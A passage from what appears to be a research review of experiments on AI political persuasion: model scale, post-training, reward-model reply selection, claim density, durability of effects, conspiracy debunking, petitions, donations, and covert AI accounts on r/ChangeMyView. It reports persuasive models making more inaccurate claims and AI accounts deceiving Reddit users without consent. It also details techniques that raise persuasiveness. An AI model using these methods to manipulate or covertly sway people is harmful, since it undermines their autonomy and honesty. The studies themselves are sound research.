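where N is the number of parameters and 37.9 billion is the average in the sample. Multiplying N by ten adds 1.26 × ln(10), or about 2.9 points, wherever the model starts. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and so does going from 70 billion to 700 billion, although the second step takes ten times as many extra parameters. This is what diminishing returns means here. The estimate is also imprecise, and a tenfold increase could plausibly add anything from 1.5 to 4.3 points.

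This equation is logarithmic, so it has no ceiling. The researchers then tried other curves, and the one that fitted best was an S-shaped curve that flattens out at the top. Compared with a model with 300 billion parameters, that curve predicts that a model with 3 trillion would be less than one point more persuasive, and one with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. The logarithmic equation predicts gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points. The S-shaped curve fits only somewhat better, and the two curves differ most at sizes that nobody had tested.

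Larger models may have been more persuasive mainly because small models often wrote garbled text or wandered off the subject. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for whether messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side, size no longer had a statistically significant effect. The best models already had perfect scores on this measure, so they could not improve on it. The analysis doesn't prove that coherence caused the difference, but that would explain why models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the most advanced models in the experiment.

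Those two models are now several generations old, and none of the 24 had been trained specifically to persuade. An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024), put the ceiling for such messages at about 12 points but said it could be higher for models trained to persuade. The experiment also tested only single messages, like an email or a social media post. A model might make better use of its abilities in a conversation, where it can answer objections.

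### Training and instructions can matter more than size

The largest study of AI persuasion in conversation appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. By varying the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant, the researchers could estimate how much each contributed:

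| Change | Added persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
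| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

The first row measures scale by computing power, which grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. A hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.2 points to the 10.6 points for the best models of early 2025, making a conversation about 30 per cent more persuasive. If the share of people persuaded rose in proportion, a campaign could get the same benefit by reaching 30 per cent more people.

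The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. At 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, getting the same improvement from scale alone would take about 160 times as much. The difference presumably comes from post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from text, but the researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. Among models that companies had post-trained using their own methods, they found no reliable relation between scale and persuasiveness. The newer GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, both thought to be considerably larger.

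The preprint *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) also tested ways of training models to be more persuasive. Training them to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations did almost nothing. It worked better to use a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This increased the opinion shift produced by a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

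In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg concludes that very small, widely available models can be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. But the small model relied on a version of GPT-4o to score its replies, and building that reward model took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Few campaigns could build one from scratch, but many could use one if someone released it. The UK AI Security Institute forbids sharing most transcripts from the later experiments with debaters, partly because others could train persuasive models on them.

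One step in the argument that AI persuasion will scale is that one side has much better AI than its rivals. That step is weaker if small models can nearly match large ones. Big developers would also find it harder to prevent misuse, because they can't enforce their rules on people running open models. However, the gains from commercial post-training suggest that the companies could keep an advantage, since only they know how to reproduce those gains.

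Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence mattered about as much as the reward model did for open models. Models given this instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Both techniques were developed for human persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that they may do worse only when AI uses them, since people may see AI as less empathetic.

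The advantage of conversation contradicts Argyle and colleagues' finding that interaction was not clearly better than a generic message. Their experiments were much smaller and could have missed a gain of about three points. Some of that gain may come from the extra information in a long conversation.

### Personal data adds less than half a point

Early experiments left it unclear whether tailoring messages to individuals helped a little or not at all. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) fed users' data to GPT-4 as it wrote and found no statistically significant advantage over generic messages. In the *Science* study, which was large enough to detect a very small benefit, personalization added 0.43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points.

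The researchers tested three ways of personalizing the model's messages. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with personal data, and gave such data to the reward model. The data included age, gender, ideology and party. No method increased persuasion by more than one point in any experiment.

This fits Coppock's view that people respond to the same information in much the same way. If different people needed very different arguments, knowing who they were would help more. A campaign might still personalize its messages, since a 5 per cent improvement is worthwhile if it costs almost nothing.

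An assistant with a record of years of conversations has far more information about its user than the nine survey facts these models had. The record might include which worries keep coming up or which sources the person trusts. Tests that use only the survey facts are a poor measure of how much this information would help an assistant persuade its user.

### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims made by the models, after confirming that its ratings broadly matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. When told to rely on facts and evidence, the newer model was accurate 62 per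 cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 percentage points.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalization. Such an AI would move the average participant by 15.9 points and people who initially disagreed by 26.1, compared with 9.4 and 15.2 in the average condition. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. Of these, 30 per cent would be inaccurate instead of 16 per cent, or nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

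False claims do not seem to make these models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. It is more likely that a model pushed to keep producing evidence runs short of good evidence and adds inaccurate claims instead. If so, developers could make persuasive models more honest without making them much less persuasive. Imitating successful conversations had roughly this result, raising accuracy by 4.9 percentage points with no loss of persuasion.

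### Slowing the AI down

Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, seems to explain much of the variation in persuasiveness. In the *Science* study, it accounted for 44 per cent of the variation across all conditions and 75 per cent among models that companies had post-trained. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with a persuasive gain of 0.3 points.

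The later experiments with elite debaters, whose replies were less than a fifth as long as AI's, tested this idea more directly. In the second of these experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before replying and write at human length. Models tend to ignore exact word limits, so the researchers gave each model a new target every day:

target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

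Here E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of messages collected. If the goal is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 halfway through, its target for the remaining half is (51 − 30) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. The slowed-down AI ended up averaging 55 words.

The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the slowed-down AI had no detectable lead (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). People talked to it for just as many turns, so its weaker result was not due to people leaving early. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by about half as much.

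This is good evidence that AI's advantage depends on speed and volume, but the restriction changed several things at once. Participants waited a minute and a half for each reply, and the replies were shorter and less informative. To isolate the effect of claims, researchers would have to vary the number of claims in each reply while keeping speed and length the same.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, with an R² of 0.89. R² is the share of the variation between groups that a fitted line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. The line is straight only if the number of claims is on a logarithmic axis, where going from 5 to 10 claims covers the same distance as going from 20 to 40. In symbols:

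effect = a + b × ln(number of claims)

Every doubling of the number of claims therefore adds the same amount, and each claim adds less than the one before. The two AI conditions allow a rough estimate of b. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, so b is about 4.2 ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12), or 3.7. On that curve, the 13th claim adds 0.3 points, the 38th adds 0.1, and doubling from 37 claims to 74 would add 2.6.

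The relationship is a correlation between groups that also differed in other ways, and it doesn't fit every comparison. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies that they made between four and five after coaching. The slowed-down AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen stronger claims, or persuaded people in ways that a count of claims misses.

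Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims might persuade better. Each claim might add a little to the effect. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The last possibility is the most worrying, because people could be persuaded without thinking about the claims. It also fits the finding that counting only accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than counting all claims.

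### Newer models against campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested whether newer models had become more persuasive than campaign advertisements, which earlier chatbots had only matched. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 Americans and used four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Talking to AI raised the share in favour of making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5.

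The minimum wage comparison is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead used the advertisement's effect from their 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two studies' participants. The adjustment lowered the estimated effect from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for AI. Without the adjustment, AI's lead would be 3.9 points instead of 7.7.

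These models are therefore probably more persuasive than advertisements once people are paying attention. It is less certain that this is because models improved. The researchers did not test an old model alongside the new ones, so differences in participants or advertisements could explain part of the change. If the immigration result did reflect better models, and nothing else in the 2025 cost estimate changed, AI's cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, from $48–74 to roughly $32–49.

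In November 2025 the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on another 6,157 people, this time without an advertisement. On the minimum wage, GPT-5 had a larger effect than GPT-4.1 had in August (14.5 percentage points against 11.7). The new Claude model had a slightly larger effect than the old one, and the new Gemini model had a slightly smaller one. But Grok 4 was in both experiments, and its effect fell from 12.7 to 10.7. In the second experiment, models argued on both sides and always against the participant's view, so the results are not strictly comparable. Since the same model's effect changed by two points between experiments, gains of similar size in the others are weak evidence that newer models are more persuasive.

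Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recent improvements in general ability have substantially increased persuasiveness. The ranking of the models gives some reason for doubt, because a model can evidently become much better at exams without becoming a leading persuader. Grok 4 was the least persuasive overall in both experiments, although xAI reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge.

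The same experiments also complicate the claims-based explanation. Chen's team used the fact-based instruction from the *Science* study, word for word, and found no overall benefit. It seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 percentage points with it and 20.4 without. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers did not persuade people more. People were persuaded more in conversations that suggested actions, such as calling a state representative, but the models may have suggested actions mostly to people who were already changing their minds.

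The two sets of findings can be partly reconciled. Chen's team had an AI system rate the prominence of sources and numbers from 1 to 5 rather than count claims. Newer models may also offer plenty of facts without being told to, so that the instruction mainly changes their tone, but that would not explain why the instruction made GPT-5 so much worse. Claim density may explain why AI beats people who type slowly better than it predicts which of two recent models will be more persuasive.

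### Where a ceiling might lie

Reading speed probably limits how far one conversation can move people. Unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, in six or seven replies of about 294 words each. Reading that at 240 words a minute would take about eight minutes, more than half of a typical 14-minute conversation. A model that wrote twice as much would leave the person almost no time to reply.

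But models could fit more claims into the same space. The slowed-down AI made one claim about every 29 words, while the unrestricted AI made one about every 52. At the slowed-down AI's rate, 1,900 words would hold about 65 claims. If the logarithmic relation still held, that would add roughly two points, though text that dense might also put people off.

The top of the opinion scale also limits persuasion, but the public as a whole is still far from it. If the average person starts at 50, the average effect can be at most 50 points, about four times what AI achieved against the debaters.

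Fixed attitudes are probably a more serious obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues cite influential theories of communication that predict hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. If those theories are right, the limit is probably much lower for opinions of US presidential candidates than for opinions of an unfamiliar ballot measure.

The results so far don't show clearly how close AI is to the limit of how far people can be persuaded. Combining several techniques seems to achieve about as much as the sum of their separate gains, but it should achieve much less if people were already almost as persuaded as they could be. Adding the gains from the fact-based instruction, the reward model and personal data to the newer GPT-4o's 11.8 points gives about 15, close to the 15.9 that the researchers estimated for the best combination. This is only a rough check, because the separate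 averages overlap.

Other results look more like a plateau. The reward model helped commercial models much less than open ones, although the researchers suggest this is because commercial models draft very similar replies, leaving less to choose between. The AI persuaders in the debater experiments, some of them about a year newer than that GPT-4o, moved opinions by about 13 points, which is a small improvement at most, and the issues were different. Those experiments ended in May 2026, so they did not test models released since.

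No study has found the upper limit of AI persuasion. To find it, researchers could randomly vary the number of claims a model makes, from a handful to well over a hundred, and see where the effect stops growing. They would also need to test old and new models side by side on the same issues, year after year. These experiments would find the limit only for a single conversation, though people can have more than one.

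## How long the effects last and whether people act on them

Most experiments measure opinions within minutes of the conversation, but elections and referendums may be weeks or months away. How much of the effect remains by then depends on the subject. The longest-lasting effects found so far come from conversations about conspiracy theories.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Participants first described in their own words the theory and the evidence they found convincing. The model condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only participants who gave a rating of at least 50.

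The model then received the person's explanation and rating, with instructions to argue the person out of the theory. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

Costello and colleagues designed the conversations this way because they suspected that earlier attempts at debunking had been too general. Two people who believe the same theory may rely on different evidence, and committed believers often know more about it than the sceptics who argue with them. An AI model can respond to the specific evidence a person mentions, which is a different kind of tailoring from adjusting a message to someone's age or party.

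The conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control chat did in the first of two experiments, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Across both, belief fell by roughly 20 per cent. It fell even on politically charged subjects, by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and 11.8 points for theories about Covid-19. The effect was 5.8 points among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

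Most participants still believed their conspiracy theory afterwards, as Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* reports. In the first experiment, 27.4 per cent of those who discussed their theory with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. The difference of 25 people per 100 is still far larger than the one or two per 100 that a chatbot won over in the US presidential experiment.

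Costello and colleagues contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. Both times, average belief was within one point of where it had been right after the conversation. About 14 per cent of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original level of belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

These figures come from the original paper, which contained errors. Its description of who was screened out did not match the published analysis, and a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* while it checked a corrected analysis. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still report a reduction of about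 20 per cent that lasted two months.

The errors are a reason not to rely on the exact figures, but the main result looks sound. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced that result in two independent experiments.

### Why the conversations work

Later studies suggest that debunking conversations with AI persuade people mainly through facts. *Just the facts* reports an experiment with 1,297 people that varied features of the conversations across eight versions. The effect persisted through most of these changes. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues likewise attribute the effect mainly to factual content.

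*AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, a study of 955 people, found that conversations with an AI still reduced these beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a person. This suggests that the effect does not depend entirely on people seeing a machine as impartial. A campaign or covert account that hid its use of AI would therefore not necessarily be less persuasive.

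Long-established conspiracy theories are easier to counter in one respect, because a model can draw on decades of published rebuttals. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments in which a chatbot countered conspiracy beliefs about events that had only just happened, even though investigators had established few facts. The experiments involved 1,514 people who held such beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot's instructions were to ask questions, admit when nobody knew the answer and refer people to credible sources.

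AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Costello and others reported this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, a 2026 preprint that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. How long these false beliefs last matters a great deal to whether AI could destroy a public's shared facts. If they last as long as the corrections did, a single conversation could mislead someone for months.

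### Why a correction may outlast a change of opinion

A lasting correction of a conspiracy belief is weak evidence that AI can produce lasting changes of opinion on a contested policy. A conspiracy theory often depends on a few factual claims. Someone may believe that explosives must have brought down the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel cannot melt steel. If they learn that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, they no longer have that reason for their belief, and they are unlikely to come across a good argument that restores it.

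Baum and colleagues expect persuasion on policy to be short-lived when people often encounter information that conflicts with what persuaded them. Someone may accept every fact in an argument for a higher minimum wage and hear an equally good argument about job losses the next day. Supporters and opponents of a tax or a candidate are in the news all the time. The effect of arguing someone out of a conspiracy theory may last longer, because few people hear a well-informed defence of their theory every week.

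Zaller's account of how people answer surveys gives another reason. If people form a policy opinion from whatever ideas are uppermost in their minds, an argument loses influence as they stop thinking about it, even if nobody refutes it. By contrast, people can decide once whether an event was a hoax and then leave the question alone.

But Baum and colleagues cite research in which the effects of factual information about climate change and crime faded fairly quickly. The effects of the conspiracy conversations may have lasted because the AI answered each person's own reasons for believing, or because few people heard a rebuttal afterwards. An experiment could separate these explanations by sending some participants fresh arguments for the conspiracy theory a week later.

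### What remains after a month, and after ten

Follow-ups on political opinions have all found substantial fading:

| Study | Subject | Time since the conversation | What remained of AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory the person believed | 2 months | No detectable decline |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | About 1 month | Roughly a third |
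| *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* | British political issues | About 1 month | Up to about half |
| Chen and colleagues | Benefits for immigrants in the US illegally | 5 weeks | 0.206 of 0.363 scale points (57%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Ten UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points (14%) |

Chen and colleagues used a five-point scale. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the chatbot's effect fell from about 9 points to about 5. The effect of the three-minute video of a human advocate faded just as much, from 0.349 to 0.196 points on the original scale. The effects of persuasion on this issue therefore seem to fade whether the source is a chatbot or a human.

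The longest follow-up is by Hackenburg and colleagues, who contacted their participants again in September 2026, a median of 10 months later in the experiments with laypeople and debaters and five months later in the one with canvassers. Human persuaders had moved opinions by 7.3 points immediately after the conversation, but only 0.4 points remained at follow-up, which was indistinguishable from zero.

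AI began with a 5.6-point lead over the human persuaders and was still 1.5 points more persuasive later. It is less certain that AI's effect fades more slowly than theirs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3 to 26 per cent of the original effect, and the humans could also have kept as much as 26 per cent of theirs.

Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster. Its long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last. The follow-up showed no sign of faster fading. That is mildly reassuring, because it is weak evidence against one possible explanation of AI's advantage, that people take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without thinking about any of them. It doesn't rule this out, because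 so little of either effect was left to compare.

The results also suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If it faded at a constant rate, the share left after time t would be

share left = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

where h is the half-life, the time it takes to lose half of the effect. Chen and colleagues' results imply a half-life of about six weeks. At that rate, less than 1 per cent would remain after 10 months, or about 0.1 points of the original 12.9, and the actual figure was 1.9. The two studies covered different issues in different countries, so this comparison is only suggestive. But Baum and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on partisan media with the same pattern, in which about half of the effect disappeared within ten days and the rest held for up to a month.

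The invented campaign in the arithmetic of scale kept half of the 10,000 people it persuaded. If 14 per cent is closer to the truth for a vote ten months away, it keeps 1,400. This assumes that the share of people who stay persuaded equals the share of points that remain, which may be wrong if some people keep their new opinion entirely and others drop it. A campaign can avoid most of the loss by holding its conversations shortly before the vote, but in the general elections Kalla and Broockman studied, contact at that stage usually failed to persuade voters.

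### Who comes back, and what changes in the meantime

Some participants don't return for follow-ups, and those who do may be the ones the conversation affected most. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 3,412 of 5,198 participants (66 per cent) returned. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,782 of 4,055 (69 per cent) did.

A conservative estimate assumes that the effect disappeared in everyone who did not return for the follow-up survey. The average effect is then the effect among those who returned multiplied by the share who returned. For Chen and colleagues, this gives 0.206 × 0.66, or about 0.14 scale points, which is 37 per cent of the original effect, compared with 57 per cent among those who returned. For Hackenburg and colleagues, it gives about 1.3 points. The true averages are probably higher, since most people miss a survey for reasons unrelated to its subject.

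Hackenburg and colleagues also calculated the immediate effect from the same conversations they later followed up, so the fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points does not come from comparing different people. Participants who had talked to AI and to humans returned at similar rates. However, the researchers registered their main experiments in advance but not the follow-up.

The topic probably explains part of the difference between the studies. Voters in a US presidential race hear about the candidates every day, which may be why only about a third of that effect lasted a month. Tuition fees for immigrants in the country illegally get much less attention, so participants in Chen and colleagues' study may have heard little afterwards to change their minds back. The type of question may also matter. Baum and colleagues found that people's views on which technology companies the government should break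 up held better than their general attitudes to the industry.

An effect can also disappear without anyone changing their mind back, because it is measured as the difference between the people who talked to the AI and a control group. If everyone hears the same arguments on the news six months later, the control group catches up. The people the AI persuaded might keep their new opinion, but they would have reached it anyway. This could account for some of the decline over ten months, though nobody can tell how much from the averages alone.

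### Whether repetition makes up for fading

Someone who runs a chatbot with regular users does not have to rely on one conversation. If each conversation adds e points and a share r of the total remains when the next one takes place, the total after many conversations settles at

effect just after a conversation = e ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose a monthly conversation adds 10 points and half of the effect remains after a month. Over many months, the total climbs toward 20 points just after each conversation, twice the effect of a single one, and falls back to about 10 just before the next.

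The formula assumes that the tenth conversation adds as much as the first, which is unlikely. If every conversation after the first adds only 5 points, because the person has already heard the best arguments, the total settles at 5 ÷ 0.5, or 10 points, and each repetition only restores the original effect. Whether a trusted assistant could move its users much further than a stranger's chatbot therefore depends heavily on how much later conversations add.

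Baum and colleagues studied the effects of partisan news over two weeks. In their first experiment, Americans read a Fox News article against legalizing marijuana, an MSNBC article in favour, or an article about grocery shopping. A week later they read another article, and a week after that they only answered questions. Reading a single Fox article made people's opinions more conservative, and the effect lasted at least two weeks. The MSNBC article had no clear effect.

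People who read two articles from the same outlet were not detectably more persuaded than people who read only the second. But the experiment was too small to settle the question. It had nine possible combinations of articles, and each combination the researchers compared had at most 148 people. The effect of reading two Fox articles could have been anywhere from nearly six times the effect of reading one to more than four times that effect in the opposite direction.

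Earlier research gives limited support to the idea that the effects of repeated exposure add up. Baum and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second dose of like-minded news had a further but smaller effect, and another in which repetition had no further effect. They also note that hearing opposing arguments can undo the added effect of repetition. Most of this evidence concerns people who read or watch the same outlet, whereas a chatbot can bring up new arguments or return to an objection the person raised last time.

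A study of repeated chatbot conversations could be much smaller. Researchers could give one group a persuasive conversation in each of two successive months, and another group a neutral chat in the first month and a persuasive conversation in the second. If a conversation adds 10 points and half of that lasts a month, the first group should finish 5 points ahead, provided the effects add up. With a standard deviation of 25 points, about 400 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If only two-thirds came back for the second month, the researchers would need to start with about 600 per group.

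Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. Many participants took part several times, but within each study they discussed a different issue each time. The researchers conclude that AI's influence may depend on how often people talk to it, because its advantage over humans was much smaller after several months.

### Getting people to sign

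The ultimate aim of persuasion is often to get people to act, but a persuaded person may do nothing. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments in which AI models asked British adults to support real petitions. The eight petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. Conversations averaged about seven minutes. To count as having signed, participants had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition, and submit the form.

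In the first experiment, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher among people who had talked to a persuasive AI than among those who had a neutral chat. In the second it was 19.7 points higher. The effects on money and effort were smaller:

| Behaviour | Experiment | Effect of talking to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | First | +12.8 percentage points |
| Signing the petition | Second | +19.7 percentage points |
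| Share of a bonus donated to the organization | First | +4.9 percentage points |
| Keeping a donation with the organization instead of switching charity | First | +11.3 percentage points |
| Choosing the organization over another charity | Second | +6.1 percentage points |
| Clicks, out of 100, in a dull task that raised money | First | +2.3 |

The last result depended partly on a single petition about child poverty and was no longer statistically significant without it. The pattern is what one would expect if AI is better at prompting easy actions than ones that require money or effort.

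The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. More surprisingly, the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was statistically significant.

Correlations based on so few comparisons are very imprecise. With 15 data points, a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight, the interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The true relationship could therefore be fairly strong. The correlations also compare versions of the AI rather than individual people, so they don't show whether participants who changed their minds were more likely to sign than those who didn't.

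Other results make it more plausible that persuasion really does affect opinions and actions differently. Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people make a specific plan to act, at 21.2. In versions where people reported learning more, their opinions changed more, but they were no more likely to sign.

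The AI also seems to have changed opinions and prompted signatures in different groups of people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. Facts help to convince sceptics, but supporters who have never signed anything may only need to be asked.

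This makes even a large effect on opinions in an experiment a poor basis for predicting how many people will act. High claim density may best explain why AI changes more minds than debaters do, but it might do little for a campaign that wants signatures or donations.

### Giving money, once

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against professional fundraisers from AppcoUK, a British firm whose canvassers had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants had a text conversation with one of 18 canvassers, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain concretely what individual donations achieve.

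AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the neutral chat, and canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. AI raised more than canvassers because the share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher and those who gave donated about 13 pence more.

This is strong evidence that AI can affect behaviour as well as survey answers, but the stakes were low. Participants gave away part of a bonus rather than money they already had. AppcoUK's canvassers had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors in their actual work for the charity, an average of about £36.50 per donor.

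About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and decided again how much to donate. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at least two-thirds of its original 14.7 pence lead had disappeared.

The fading of persuasion matters less for donations than for opinions, because the charity keeps the money after the effect has faded. A signature on a petition also remains if the signer later loses interest. An AI persuader can therefore have a lasting effect without changing anyone's mind for long, if it gets people to act during the conversation or soon after. It could also ask them to sign up for a monthly payment, which would continue until they cancelled it.

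Votes are harder to collect this way, because the campaign has to wait for polling to open. Early and postal voting shorten the wait, and an AI could help a supporter plan when and how to vote. The petition results suggest that helping supporters vote might work better than arguing with opponents, although each extra supporter who turns out changes the margin by only half as much as a voter who switches sides. But signing a petition takes a minute on a screen the person is already using, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's persuasiveness may differ when the stakes are higher, such as when people choose a candidate or make a large donation.

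## Covert AI accounts on Reddit and in influence operations

Participants in the AI experiments described so far had all agreed to take part in a study, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating community of almost 4 million users, without telling its members or moderators. *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract the researchers circulated anonymously, describes the study as the first large field experiment on AI persuasion.

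### How the experiment worked

People post an opinion on r/ChangeMyView and invite others to argue against it. If a comment makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards its writer a delta (∆), a public token for a changed view, even if the change is small. In an example the researchers give, a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects gave one delta for points the poster had overlooked and another for an argument that all teachers should be paid more.

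The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalized replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. Community-aligned replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

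Each reply went through several steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet screened out posts that nobody could answer without knowledge from after 2023.
2. The models wrote 16 draft replies.
3. An AI judge compared the drafts in a knockout tournament until one was left.
4. A researcher checked the text for harmful or unethical content.
5. One of the accounts posted the reply after a random delay, usually of around 15 minutes.

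The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded deleted posts and analysed the remaining 478. They also compared AI with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The "experts" among these members had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Regular members AI outperformed | Experts AI outperformed |
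|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99% | 98% |
| Generic AI | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 99% | 96% |
| Community-aligned AI | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 89% | 75% |
| Human baseline | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 | | |

Personal data made no clear difference, much as in the survey experiments. Training on successful comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive, if anything.

### Whether AI was three to six times as persuasive as people

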